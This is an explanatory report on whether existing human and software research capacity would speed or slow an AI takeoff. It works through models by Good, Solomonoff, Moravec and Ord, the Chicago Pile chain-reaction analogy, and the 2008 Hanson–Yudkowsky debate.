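# Whether existing human and software research capacity affects how fast AI self-improvement would proceed

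## The question and the terms it needs

In writing on the future of artificial intelligence (AI), a takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how long a takeoff would last. The usual reason for expecting a short one is a feedback loop. Designing AI is intellectual work, and the statistician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that an AI that did this work well could help design a better AI, which could then help design an even better one.

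People already do AI research with compilers, search engines, chip-design programs and, increasingly, AI systems. A first human-level AI would join this large, well-equipped workforce, so it is not obvious that its arrival would change the pace. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, an essay that dates largely from 2014, Tomasik asks what is special about the moment when machines can understand and modify themselves, given that human programmers already understand and improve the code of existing AI systems. By his rough estimate, if a human-level AI could think 10,000 times as fast as a person, and if research output rose in proportion to thinking speed, the machine would be worth 10,000 engineers. Tomasik expected the world to have far more than 10,000 AI developers by then, so one such machine would not even double the workforce.

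Because AI can be copied, it could add far more research capacity than a single new researcher would. *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, an essay on the pace of AI progress, considers a research workforce that grows about 100,000 times, from hundreds of experts to tens of millions, once AI can do the experts' job. Much of the disagreement about takeoff is about which of these two cases is closer to the truth, and how quickly the first would turn into the second.

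### Terms

Research capacity means all the problem-solving work available for research at a given time, whether from people, their organisations or their software. Recursive self-improvement is AI contributing to the research that produces better AI, with or without human involvement. A program rewriting its own code is a special case. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is a mathematical paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. The paper applies the term to projects where humans still do almost all of the work, projects where AI does all of it, and everything in between, including cases where the gains soon taper off.

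Under such a broad definition, the process has probably begun. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, lists automated search for neural-network designs, automated tuning of training settings and AI-assisted chip design among the weak loops that are arguably operating now. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a civilisational catastrophe, points out that a rising share of AI in research does not demonstrate a sustained process, in which each round of improvement adds to the capacity for the next.

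An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough to make AI progress accelerate sharply. Some definitions add conditions. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, also requires that past a certain point the process sustains itself without human intervention. This report treats that condition separately, because progress could accelerate sharply while still depending on people and on ever larger purchases of chips. Self-sustaining acceleration here means AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute, the computing power used to train a model.

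The onset of a takeoff is when it starts, and its speed is how long it takes. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, describes these categories. A report on takeoff speeds from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measures from an earlier point, when AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point when it could automate all of them.

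How human research capacity affects takeoff speed depends on when the measurement starts. Open Philanthropy's measure starts at the 20% mark, when people still do most of the cognitive work, so their research capacity helps determine the speed. Bostrom's measure starts later, at human-level AI, so much of the period when people and AI share the work affects when takeoff begins. On his measure, human capacity affects speed mainly between human-level AI and crossover, the point at which an AI system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does.

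*Superintelligence 6* illustrates how far an ordinary technology is from crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend a couple of minutes a day searching, or about 0.5% of their working hours. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so Google makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast as the last, which is too small a feedback effect to notice. Google would come near crossover only if its products supported almost everything its employees did, so that a 10% improvement in the products made the employees close to 10% more productive.

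Onset, speed and self-sustaining acceleration can vary separately. Forethought describes a case in which AI help multiplies the human pace of research by ten. Each year would then bring a decade's worth of progress, which could be dangerous, but progress would follow the same curve as before, with no acceleration after the initial jump. The tuning and design programs on Genewein and colleagues' list are closer to the opposite case, an early start with a weak effect.

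### Three kinds of growth

Tomasik describes and then criticises a stylised argument that self-improvement changes everything. In this argument, AI improves by a constant amount each year while people build it, because human engineering ability stays about the same. Once AI systems design their successors, the yearly improvement rises in proportion to the AI's own level. Growth by a constant amount is linear, and growth by a constant percentage is exponential. If the percentage itself keeps rising, growth is faster than exponential. In the table, all three start from a level of 100 and grow by the same amount in the first month. The right-hand column extends an example from Forethought.

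| Month | Linear (add 10 each month) | Exponential (add 10% each month) | Faster than exponential (add 10%, then 20%, then 30%, and so on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 121 | 132 |
| 3 | 130 | 133 | 172 |
| 6 | 160 | 177 | 577 |
| 10 | 200 | 259 | 6,704 |

A single equation can produce all three kinds. Let A be the capability of AI on some scale and dA/dt the rate at which it improves. Then

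dA/dt = bA^p

where b is a constant that sets the overall pace and the exponent p expresses how strongly present capability feeds into further progress. If p is 0, capability makes no difference to the rate and growth is linear. If p is 1, growth is exponential. Values in between give a curve that outruns a straight line but falls behind any exponential, and diminishing returns to research can leave a feedback loop there. Above 1, growth is faster than exponential and the curve climbs towards a vertical line, a date at which the model predicts infinite capability. With p at 2 and an opening pace of 10% a month, that date is month ten.

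Forethought doubts that anyone in the field takes such a date literally. The usual claim is that the curve fits until some limit takes over, perhaps over a very large range of capability. A rising growth rate also doesn't imply that such a date exists. The values in the right-hand column of the table would keep rising for as long as the pattern held, but they would stay finite at every date.

The linear phase in the stylised argument fits the history of AI poorly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5, spending on computing hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. The product is a little over 11, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the software that uses it). This growth was exponential even though people did most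 of the research. It is weak evidence of self-improvement, though, because the supply of money, chips and researchers from outside was also growing. Exponential growth can come from a feedback loop or from inputs that themselves grow exponentially, and an observer cannot tell which from the growth curve alone.

If human-driven progress is already exponential, the change to look for is a rise in the growth rate. In Forethought's sketch of how this might happen, human research at first sets the time AI capability takes to double. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time (how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes) shortens towards the machine pace and the growth rate climbs. Growth is faster than exponential only during this transition. When the generation time can fall no further, growth settles into a much steeper exponential, and later it levels off as the scope for improvement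 runs out.

Whether growth looks linear or exponential also depends on the measure. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating scale for players. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, and Forethought notes that the programs have improved exponentially on that measure.

### Four effects of existing capacity

Existing research capacity could affect a takeoff in four ways. It drives progress before AI can; it is the baseline for measuring AI's contribution; it produces tools, data and chips that AI can later use; and it uses up the easier discoveries. A year of human research can do all four at once, so we cannot infer a large research community's effect from its size.

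Until AI can do research well, people and their software have to do it, so more of them should make the takeoff start sooner. Tomasik suspected that 10 to 50 times as much funding would speed up AI research at least tenfold. That figure is a guess, but few would dispute the direction. The effect on speed after the takeoff starts is less obvious. Tomasik argues that it is usually easier to improve something far less intelligent than yourself than to improve your equal, much as a firm that is catching up can study the market leader's designs while the leader has nobody to copy. If so, progress should be fastest while clever people work on simple machines, and should become harder once the machines match them. Existing capacity would then make the takeoff earlier, but also slower relative to the progress before it. However, the argument relies heavily on its analogy, and it addresses only the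 difficulty of each improvement, not how many researchers, human or artificial, will be working on the next one.

An AI workforce that does as much as 10,000 researchers doubles the capacity of a field with 10,000 people in it, but adds only a tenth to a field of 100,000. A large human community therefore delays crossover and points to a slower takeoff, at least in the early stages. If AI labour grows by repeated doubling, a human community ten times the size delays crossover by between three and four doublings, which could take years or only weeks, depending on how fast developers can add chips and make their software more efficient. Tomasik, who leans towards a slow takeoff, calls the speed and copiability of digital minds perhaps the strongest argument against that view. He also cites a reservation from the economist Robin Hanson, that faster minds might give a single jump in output and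 no lasting increase in the rate of growth.

The resources an AI would inherit from humans seem to be a reason to expect a faster takeoff. Tomasik says that fifteen people built Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, in about four years. They used tools that millions of others had made. A new AI would start with the same resources. Bostrom stressed two of them: the written content of civilisation, which a capable AI might read very quickly, and hardware, which a successful project could buy in much larger amounts. Both could produce a sudden gain just after AI reached human level.

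However, developers have every reason to use these resources before AI reaches human level. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked why a human-level AI that could read very fast would not already have read most of the internet on its way to becoming human-level. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review of arguments for a sudden jump in AI ability, similarly argues that if adding hardware is a cheap way to improve performance, it would be surprising if developers had not already done so. Developers now train their models on internet text from the start, and Genewein and colleagues describe data sources on that scale as close to exhaustion, with AI still short of general human ability by their account. On software, Tomasik quotes an online commenter's remark that anything one could build into a near-human AI to help it write programs would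 probably be part of ordinary programmers' tools already. The benefit from existing resources seems likely to be large, but much of it may speed up the approach to human-level AI and leave less for the takeoff itself.

Researchers tend to make the easier discoveries first, and each later one takes more work than the last. This tendency, known as ideas getting harder to find, points to a slower takeoff. Hanson, quoted by Tomasik, observes that computers and communication tools made engineers much more effective for decades without accelerating Moore's law, the long-run rise in the power of computer chips, because the design tasks got harder as the engineers got better. An AI that reached human level in a mature field would start with the problems that people were already finding difficult. However, Genewein and colleagues suggest that more capable AI might form better hypotheses and need fewer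 experiments to test them, which would offset some of the added difficulty.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research as a feedback system that may include people, laboratories and computing infrastructure. In the model, self-amplifying improvement begins when a small gain in AI's research ability raises research productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. This threshold does not correspond to any particular level of intelligence. Other things being equal, AI would then need to be more capable to cross the threshold in a field that people had already searched thoroughly than in one they had barely explored, even though their research also produces the more capable AI.

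## 1962–1985: Machine intelligence measured against a research community

In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, proposed a research programme on making people better at solving hard problems. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he treated a person and their tools, concepts and methods as one system. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), he defined augmentation as helping people to understand complex problems faster or better and to find solutions. According to *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'*, his strategy included "bootstrapping" the results at scale. In bootstrapping, a group uses its improved tools and methods to make the next round of improvements. For example, programmers with a better text editor can write the next editor sooner.

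In this proposal, the system that improves consists of people, their organisations and their computers. More capable people or better organisation could therefore speed up its improvement, as could better machines, and no machine has to match a person. The feedback may be weak, however, because many tools save their makers little time, like the faster search engine in the earlier example.

In a 1959 lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, I. J. Good said that once a machine was good enough, people could put it to work designing a better one, and that machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined the machine required as an ultraintelligent one, which can far surpass all the intellectual activities of "any man however clever". He argued that since designing machines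 is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an intelligence explosion would follow.

Good compares the machine with an individual, but a whole community designs computers. A machine that did as much as 50 of the best designers would easily meet his definition, yet it would add only 0.5% to the research capacity of a field of 10,000. Good's conclusion could still be right, because the machine might have ideas that no number of lesser minds would reach, or its owners might build thousands more. But these are additional assumptions that don't follow from his definition.

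Good considered B. V. Bowden's objection, made on British television in 1962, that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that one costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent. His reply addresses the cost of outdoing one person, but estimating when machines would substantially speed up research also requires the cost of a machine workforce as large as the human one.

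Until someone built an ultraintelligent machine, Good expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines working very closely together, with the machine supplying speed and accuracy and the person supplying imagination. He thought their results by about 1980 would attract large grants for further development. Existing research capacity would therefore help the intelligence explosion happen sooner, but Good expected ultraintelligent machines to take over the design of all later machines.

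### Solomonoff's milestones

Ray Solomonoff, who had spent his career working on mechanising inductive reasoning, compared machines with a whole profession. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) set out seven milestones, the first of which had already been reached.

| Milestone | Description | Solomonoff's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth summer meeting, the start of modern AI research | 1956 |
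| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years away, more likely 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | 5 to 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it learns | 5 to 10 years after B |
| E | A machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and science | A few years after C and D |
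| F | A machine with about the capacity of the computer science community | About 10 years after E |
| G | A machine with many times that capacity | About 2036, on his figures for hardware costs |

Solomonoff regarded milestone B as the main bottleneck, and reaching it depended on human researchers. He complained that too few of them were working on general theory and that the commercial success of expert systems, programs built from specialists' knowledge, had drawn bright graduate students away. Machines were not yet much help with milestone C either. The General Problem Solver, an early program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, had failed to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had failed to devise good rules of thumb for itself.

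Good's argument omits the step from E to F. Solomonoff put the number of creative scientists and engineers behind progress in computer science at several thousand at most. Training the first human-level machine would be expensive, but its owners could cheaply copy its memory into other machines, so he imagined 10,000 duplicates. He reasoned that the research community would then be about twice its former size and would improve computers twice as fast, so the cost of computing, which had been halving about every four years, would next halve in two years.

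### The equations

Let c be the size of the whole computer science community, human and artificial, with the human part equal to 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the yearly spending on AI researchers. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the entire human community has. The first equation is

dc/dt = Rx

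so the community grows faster as computing gets cheaper. The second is

d(ln x)/dt = gc

The left-hand side is the proportional growth rate of x. The constant g is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, which makes x double every four years when people do all the research. As AI contributes to the research, c rises, x grows faster, and each dollar adds more to c.

Since R is fixed, purchases of research capacity grow at the same proportional rate as x. Combining the equations gives

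dc/dt = R + (g/2)(c² − 1)

At the start, c is 1 and the last term is zero, so only spending enlarges the community. Once c is large, the squared term dominates, and c follows the faster-than-exponential curve of dA/dt = bA^p with p = 2. For any positive R, c reaches infinity at a finite date. Solomonoff took this as a sign that the equations break down before that date.

To put a date on this, he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. Forty years of halving would bring the price down to about $100 million, and spending $10 million a year would then correspond to an R of 0.1. The table gives the solution for this case and for spending ten times higher and ten times lower, with times in years from the start of spending.

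| R | AI does as much research as people | AI does 10 times as much | AI does 100 times as much | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.9 | 11.0 |
| 0.01 | 15.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 | 21.4 |

(Solomonoff printed 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51 years for the last column, slightly more than an exact solution gives.)

In this model, cutting spending to a hundredth delays crossover by about 14 years, but lengthens the stage from crossover to a hundredfold advantage only from 3.5 years to about 6. Spending therefore affects the date of crossover much more than the speed of progress afterwards.

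Doubling the human research community while keeping R at 0.1 barely changes the time to crossover, which goes from 5.3 years to about 5.4. AI has to do twice as much research to match the larger community, but that community also makes computing cheaper twice as fast, and the two effects almost cancel. The time from crossover to infinity falls from 5.7 years to 3.1. The earlier argument that a larger human community delays crossover therefore holds only if AI's growth doesn't depend much on human research, and in Solomonoff's equations it depends heavily on that research.

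### People and machines together

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University describes a simpler version of Solomonoff's model, in which AI does all the research. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the second takes one, because the AI researchers then think twice as fast. The third takes six months, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds four years, however many doublings it includes.

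If a fixed human staff is added that initially contributes as much as the AI, the first doubling takes one year instead of two. By then the AI's output has doubled and the humans' has not, so the combined workforce is three units instead of two, and the second doubling takes eight months instead of twelve. The human share keeps shrinking, and all the doublings together take about two and a half years. About two-thirds of the time saved comes from the first doubling.

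Human help also makes it harder to judge the later pace from the early one. Suppose the first doubling takes two years and people do half the work. Their work doesn't speed up, so the whole series of doublings takes about five years instead of four. If people do ten-elevenths of the work, the series takes nearly nine years, and the second doubling is only two months shorter than the first. An observer could easily mistake the start of such a series for ordinary exponential growth.

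The roboticist Hans Moravec modeled the same situation in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), letting W stand for the world's knowledge and V for computer speed. People add to knowledge at a constant rate of 1 and computers add to it in proportion to their speed, so dW/dt = 1 + V. Each unit of knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor, so V = e^W. Speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, if only people contribute, and dW/dt = V if only computers do. The table compares the time left before computer speed becomes infinite when computers work with people and when they work alone, assuming Solomonoff's four-year doubling for people working alone.

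| Computers' contribution relative to people's at the start | Time left if both continue | Time left if only computers continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27 years | 577 years |
| Equal | 4 years | 5.8 years |
| 10 times | 6.6 months | 6.9 months |

In this model, progress depends almost entirely on human researchers while computers contribute little. Their help still matters for a while after computers overtake them, but once computers contribute ten times as much as people, withdrawing every human researcher would delay the takeoff by about ten days. People make the takeoff happen much sooner, but they are not necessary for its final stage.

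Moravec thought that V = e^W was "surely too optimistic" because it treats innovations as independent, so that a faster algorithm, a better chip layout and a smaller circuit each multiply the benefit of the others. In fact, new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. He therefore looked for the weakest feedback that still reached infinity in a finite time. Ord restates Moravec's result using successive generations of machines. If the second, third and fourth generations are 4, 9 and 16 times as fast as the first, and so on, the times between generations add up to a finite total. If they are only 2, 3 and 4 times as fast, the total grows without limit. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that the time needed to reach infinity increases gradually as the feedback weakens toward this boundary. With b equal to 1 and a starting level of 1,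 the equation dA/dt = bA^p reaches infinity at time 1 if p is 2, at time 10 if p is 1.1 and at time 100 if p is 1.01, so an explosion predicted just above the boundary could still be too distant to matter.

### Assumptions about research and hardware

Solomonoff's second equation assumes that a community of fixed size will halve the cost of computing every four years indefinitely, which he recognised as the critical assumption. Past improvement had required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and he admitted that his confidence in those not yet discovered was only "a faith based on performance of the past". Ord notes that in practice Moore's law has needed more and more labour and capital.

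The four-year series depends heavily on how much harder each doubling is than the last. If each doubling takes 50% more work than the one before, and the AI doing the work is twice as fast each time, the doublings take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, for a total of eight years instead of four. If each takes twice as much work, the extra speed only offsets the extra work, so every doubling takes two years and growth is exponential, with no final date. If the work more than doubles each time, progress slows down.

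The first equation also assumes that money becomes working researchers at once, but chips take time to design and manufacture, particularly when they need a new production method. If no doubling can take less than six months, the series runs as before for three and a half years, and speed then doubles every six months. Speed would never become infinite, but after ten years the machines would still be about 65,000 times as fast as at the start. A manufacturing delay is therefore a much weaker objection to a large and rapid takeoff than to a literal singularity.

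Solomonoff's equations also make research output proportional to the number of researchers. In an afterthought to the paper, he suggested that this understated what machines could do. Human scientists exchange ideas slowly, mostly in words, while the parts of one large machine would have rapid access to everything the other parts were doing. He expected a machine with n times the processing capacity to be much more than n times as productive, so fewer than 10,000 human equivalents might match the computer science community. He also thought he might have underestimated the cost of human-level hardware by a factor of 3 to 10. The two errors would partly offset each other, but he suspected that the one about productivity was larger.

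The opposite error is also possible, because AI researchers working at the same time might duplicate one another's work, as human researchers can. Suppose each doubling of computing power doubles the number of AI researchers instead of their speed, and output rises with the square root of their number, so twice as many researchers produce only 41% more. The four-year series then takes nearly seven years, which is still finite. But if each doubling also requires 50% more work than the last, each takes about 6% longer than the one before, and the doublings no longer speed up.

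## 2008–2013: The nuclear chain reaction as a model of takeoff

In Solomonoff's equations, AI's feedback into computing research always dominates eventually. Feedback could also be weaker, multiplying what people achieve but fading out without them. In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to show how small a change can turn one kind of feedback into the other.

### The Chicago Pile

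When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may strike other uranium atoms and split those too. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If k is below 1, each generation of fissions is smaller than the last and the chain reaction dies out. If k is above 1, the reaction grows by itself.

*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) retells the story of Enrico Fermi's 1942 reactor from Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. Fermi's team stacked layers of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Each layer raised k, the average number of new fissions caused by each fission, because a neutron in a larger pile had more chances to hit uranium before it escaped. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. Wooden rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, held the finished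 pile below that point. On 2 December the team pulled the last rod out in steps. After each step the neutron level rose and then settled, at one point exactly where Fermi had predicted. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that the level would now keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until he stopped the reaction 28 minutes later.

At that setting k was 1.0006, so 10,000 fissions led to 10,006 in the next generation. At this rate, doubling takes ln 2 / ln 1.0006, or about 1,155 generations. Since each doubling took 120 seconds, a generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average. The run was long enough for 14 doublings, an increase of about 16,000 times.

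A tenth of a second is very long for a nuclear process. About 99.4% of the neutrons from a fission, called prompt neutrons, come out at once. The other 0.6% come later, when fragments of the split atom decay. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives the pile's k as 0.9946 if only prompt neutrons count. The reaction would have died out with those alone, so it could grow only once the delayed neutrons arrived. They arrive about 10 to 20 seconds late on average, which raises the average generation time to a tenth of a second even though they are so few.

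If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the pile would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast as it actually did, because each generation would have lasted less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves once the overall k is a little above 1.006. A rise of about half a percent in k would therefore have turned a reaction that Fermi had ample time to stop into one too fast for anyone to stop.

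### A pile with an outside source

Before the last step, k was below 1, but the neutron level settled above zero because uranium atoms occasionally split without being hit. This gave the pile a steady supply of neutrons from outside the chain reaction.

*Subcritical Multiplication Factor* (DOE, 1993), from a US Department of Energy (DOE) handbook for reactor operators, gives the example of a reactor with a k of 0.6 and a source that adds 100 neutrons per generation. The first 100 neutrons produce 60 in the next generation, and those produce 36 in the one after, while the source adds another 100 every generation. The total number of neutrons in each generation rises from 100 to 160, 196 and 218, and approaches 250.

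In general, let S be the number of neutrons that the source adds per generation and N the level at which the total settles. Each generation consists of S new neutrons and kN descended from the generation before, so N = S + kN, which gives

N = S/(1 − k)

The table applies this formula to three values of k.

| k | Level with S = 100 | Level with S = 200 | Level with S = 100 after k rises by 0.005 | Generations to reach 99% of the level |
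|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 400 | 202 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,053 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 459 |

Doubling the source doubles the level in every row, but the threshold stays at k = 1 however strong the source is. Reactor notes from nuceng.ca (2004) compare a pile below the threshold to an amplifier, and point out that the same increase in k has a larger effect the closer the pile is to the threshold. Adding 0.005 to k barely changes the level when k is 0.5, but at 0.99 it doubles the level, the same effect as doubling the source.

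The difference between the two sides of the threshold takes time to appear. Suppose two piles start with no neutrons, a source adds 100 to each pile per generation, and a generation lasts a tenth of a second. The first pile has a k of 0.9994 and the second a k of 1.0006. After ten seconds the second pile has 6% more neutrons than the first, and after two minutes it has twice as many. After 28 minutes the first has levelled off at about 167,000 per generation, while the second has reached about 4 billion.

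### Human research as the source

The formula also gives a simple picture of AI research. Let S be the number of improvements to AI that people make on their own in one research cycle. Let k be the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to by making AI better at research. The picture is only illustrative, since it treats all improvements as equal and k as fixed.

With S at 100 and k at 0.5, people produce 100 improvements per cycle and feedback adds another 100. This is the crossover point, where AI contributes as much as people do. With k at 0.9, feedback accounts for 900 of every 1,000 improvements. But if people stopped working, the next cycle would produce 900 improvements, the one after it 810, and the 44th fewer than 10. AI could therefore do most of the research well before the process could sustain itself.

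At any fixed k, doubling human research doubles the pace of progress. Above the threshold, progress grows exponentially, and doubling human research doubles its starting level. Progress then reaches each later level one doubling time sooner, but the doubling time stays the same. In this model, existing research capacity affects when progress reaches a given level more than how fast it grows.

Human research matters more if it also raises k, as Fermi's team raised it by adding layers to the pile. People might do this by building better chips or tools that make each AI improvement more useful for the next. Near the threshold, a small increase in k could matter more than a large increase in S.

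### The 2008 debate

Yudkowsky told the story of the pile during a blog debate with Robin Hanson in late 2008, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself so fast that it soon outstrips everything else. Both men expected AI to speed up growth. Hanson had predicted that after the next great change in the economy, it would double in size every month to every year. They disagreed about whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world or the whole world would speed up together.

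Yudkowsky used the pile to argue that a regular, repeating process can change its behaviour abruptly. Someone who knew only how the pile behaved with 56 layers would have expected much the same with 57. Fermi expected the change because he understood the mechanism.

This fitted Yudkowsky's wider case against extending past growth curves to AI. He argued that in the history of life so far, the designer had stayed almost the same while its products improved. Evolution worked by much the same rules for a very long time, and human brains have changed little since the invention of farming, even though science gave people better methods. An AI that could redesign itself would improve the designer too, so curves produced by a nearly constant designer would be a poor guide to its progress.

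He accepted that some feedback loops stay below the threshold. One of his examples was an optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into fast machine code. A compiler run on its own code might become 20% faster and use the extra speed to find a few more optimisations. The total gain would rise to 24%, then 24.8%, and level off at 25%. This is the outside-source formula with S at 20% and k at 0.2.

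Hanson had opened the debate twelve days before the post on the pile by describing an imaginary company called UberTool. The company plans to improve a set of tools that help improve one another, and to keep the results to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of success. He wrote that tools have always helped make other tools, and that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

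Engelbart came closer to carrying out the UberTool plan than anyone else Hanson knew, through his bootstrapping strategy. His skilled team demonstrated the mouse and hypertext in 1968. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have changed this, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

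In the pile analogy, this argument is about size. Neutrons escape easily from a small pile, and a small team can follow up only a few of the improvements its ideas make possible. The same ideas might have a k well below 1 inside the team and a higher k in the whole field. If so, the feedback is strong partly because of existing research capacity, and a project that cut itself off from the field would lose much of that feedback. Engelbart's case supports this for teams of people, but it is weaker evidence about an AI project that could run thousands of copies of its own researcher.

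Hanson also tested Yudkowsky's account against history. If changes to the designer matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth rates far more than farming or industry did. Hanson thought the three had raised growth by similar factors. He doubted that writing had caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote was little help to farmers. His preferred explanation for industry was networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large enough to support them. If so, the scale of the existing community would again be a cause of faster growth. However, the test depends on estimates of prehistoric growth, for which the evidence is poor.

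The comparison with Fermi's pile persuaded few of Hanson's defenders. A reader of *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* objected that Hanson had never denied that cycles could produce sudden change, and that Hanson, like Fermi, was the one with a worked-out theory. Another answered that Fermi had described a precise mechanism and confirmed it by experiment, whereas Hanson had drawn a line through a few historical events. This reader added that Yudkowsky had no mathematical model either. Hanson conceded that economists' models of growth were far less precise than the theory of fission, but thought them at least as well tested against reality as Yudkowsky's ideas. He still doubted a sudden takeoff in 2016 and explained why in *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (Open Philanthropy, 2016).

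### Returns on reinvestment

In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky turned the comparison into a question about investment. An AI or a society can use some of its thinking to get better at thinking, by improving its algorithms or obtaining more and faster computers. The question is how much additional thinking ability each such investment returns, and whether that is enough to support further rounds. He said that he was not arguing by analogy and that the pile was just a simple process to start with. He then used the pile to describe three positions.

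With k below 1, self-improvement fizzles. This could happen if returns grow only as the logarithm of the work invested, because each further gain requires searching a vastly larger number of possibilities. Millions of AIs as able as the mathematician John von Neumann would then achieve little more than one. With base-2 logarithms, for example, 1,000 units of work would return 9.97 units, and reinvesting them would raise the total work to about 1,010 units but the return to only 9.98. This assumes that work and returns are in the same units, which the report does not establish.

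With k slightly above 1, AI speeds up growth gradually. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it. The argument for it is that the world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, which implies a k slightly above 1. The economy is already full of intelligent agents who invent things and reinvest the proceeds, and it is unclear why replacing some of them with machines should change the pattern. One AI would also be insignificant beside more than seven billion people, so the world's research would drive AI progress for some time after AI reached human level.

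Yudkowsky leaned towards a k far above 1 combined with a short generation time. He called such an AI "prompt critical", because it could improve its code or rent more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. In this analogy, slow investments correspond to delayed neutrons. He compared an investment that returns 100 times the outlay in a year with one that returns 1.001 times the outlay in an hour. If the proceeds can be reinvested immediately, the hourly investment multiplies the outlay by a factor of more than 6,000 in a year.

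### Growth per generation and growth per year

The report's use of k confused some readers. One pointed out that any constant k above 1 already gives exponential growth, so no constant k could make growth "explode above" an exponential, as the report put it. The same reader noted that a savings account seemed to have a higher k than the pile, even though savings accounts do not grow explosively.

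The savings account is the easier puzzle. k measures growth per generation, and the growth rate over time also depends on how long a generation lasts. If T is the generation time, then

growth rate = ln k / T

An account that pays 2% a year has a k of 1.02 and a T of one year, so its balance doubles in 35 years. The pile had a k of only 1.0006, but its T was a tenth of a second, so its reaction rate doubled in two minutes.

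For the same reason, the growth of the world economy does not imply that k is roughly 1. If the economy grows by 3% a year, k is 1.03 when the proceeds of one round of invention take a year to produce the next, 1.34 when they take ten years, and 2.1 when they take 25. Part of the growth also comes from a rising population, which the formula would count under S.

The objection about exponential growth is mathematically correct. An AI with a constant k of 1.5 and a generation time of one month would improve 130-fold every year. That would be an explosion in the everyday sense, but the growth rate would never rise. Growth becomes faster than exponential only if k increases or T gets shorter. Yudkowsky expected both, since a more capable AI should find better improvements and could find them sooner. But this is an additional claim about research that does not follow from k being above 1.

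### The evidence for high returns

Yudkowsky's main evidence was the evolution of human intelligence. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each step up in intelligence were much harder than the last, the later steps should have taken far longer. Natural selection is a slow and wasteful process that tries changes blindly. If roughly steady pressure from such a process could keep producing smarter brains, he argued, a designer that became smarter as it worked should make the same kind of progress at an increasing rate.

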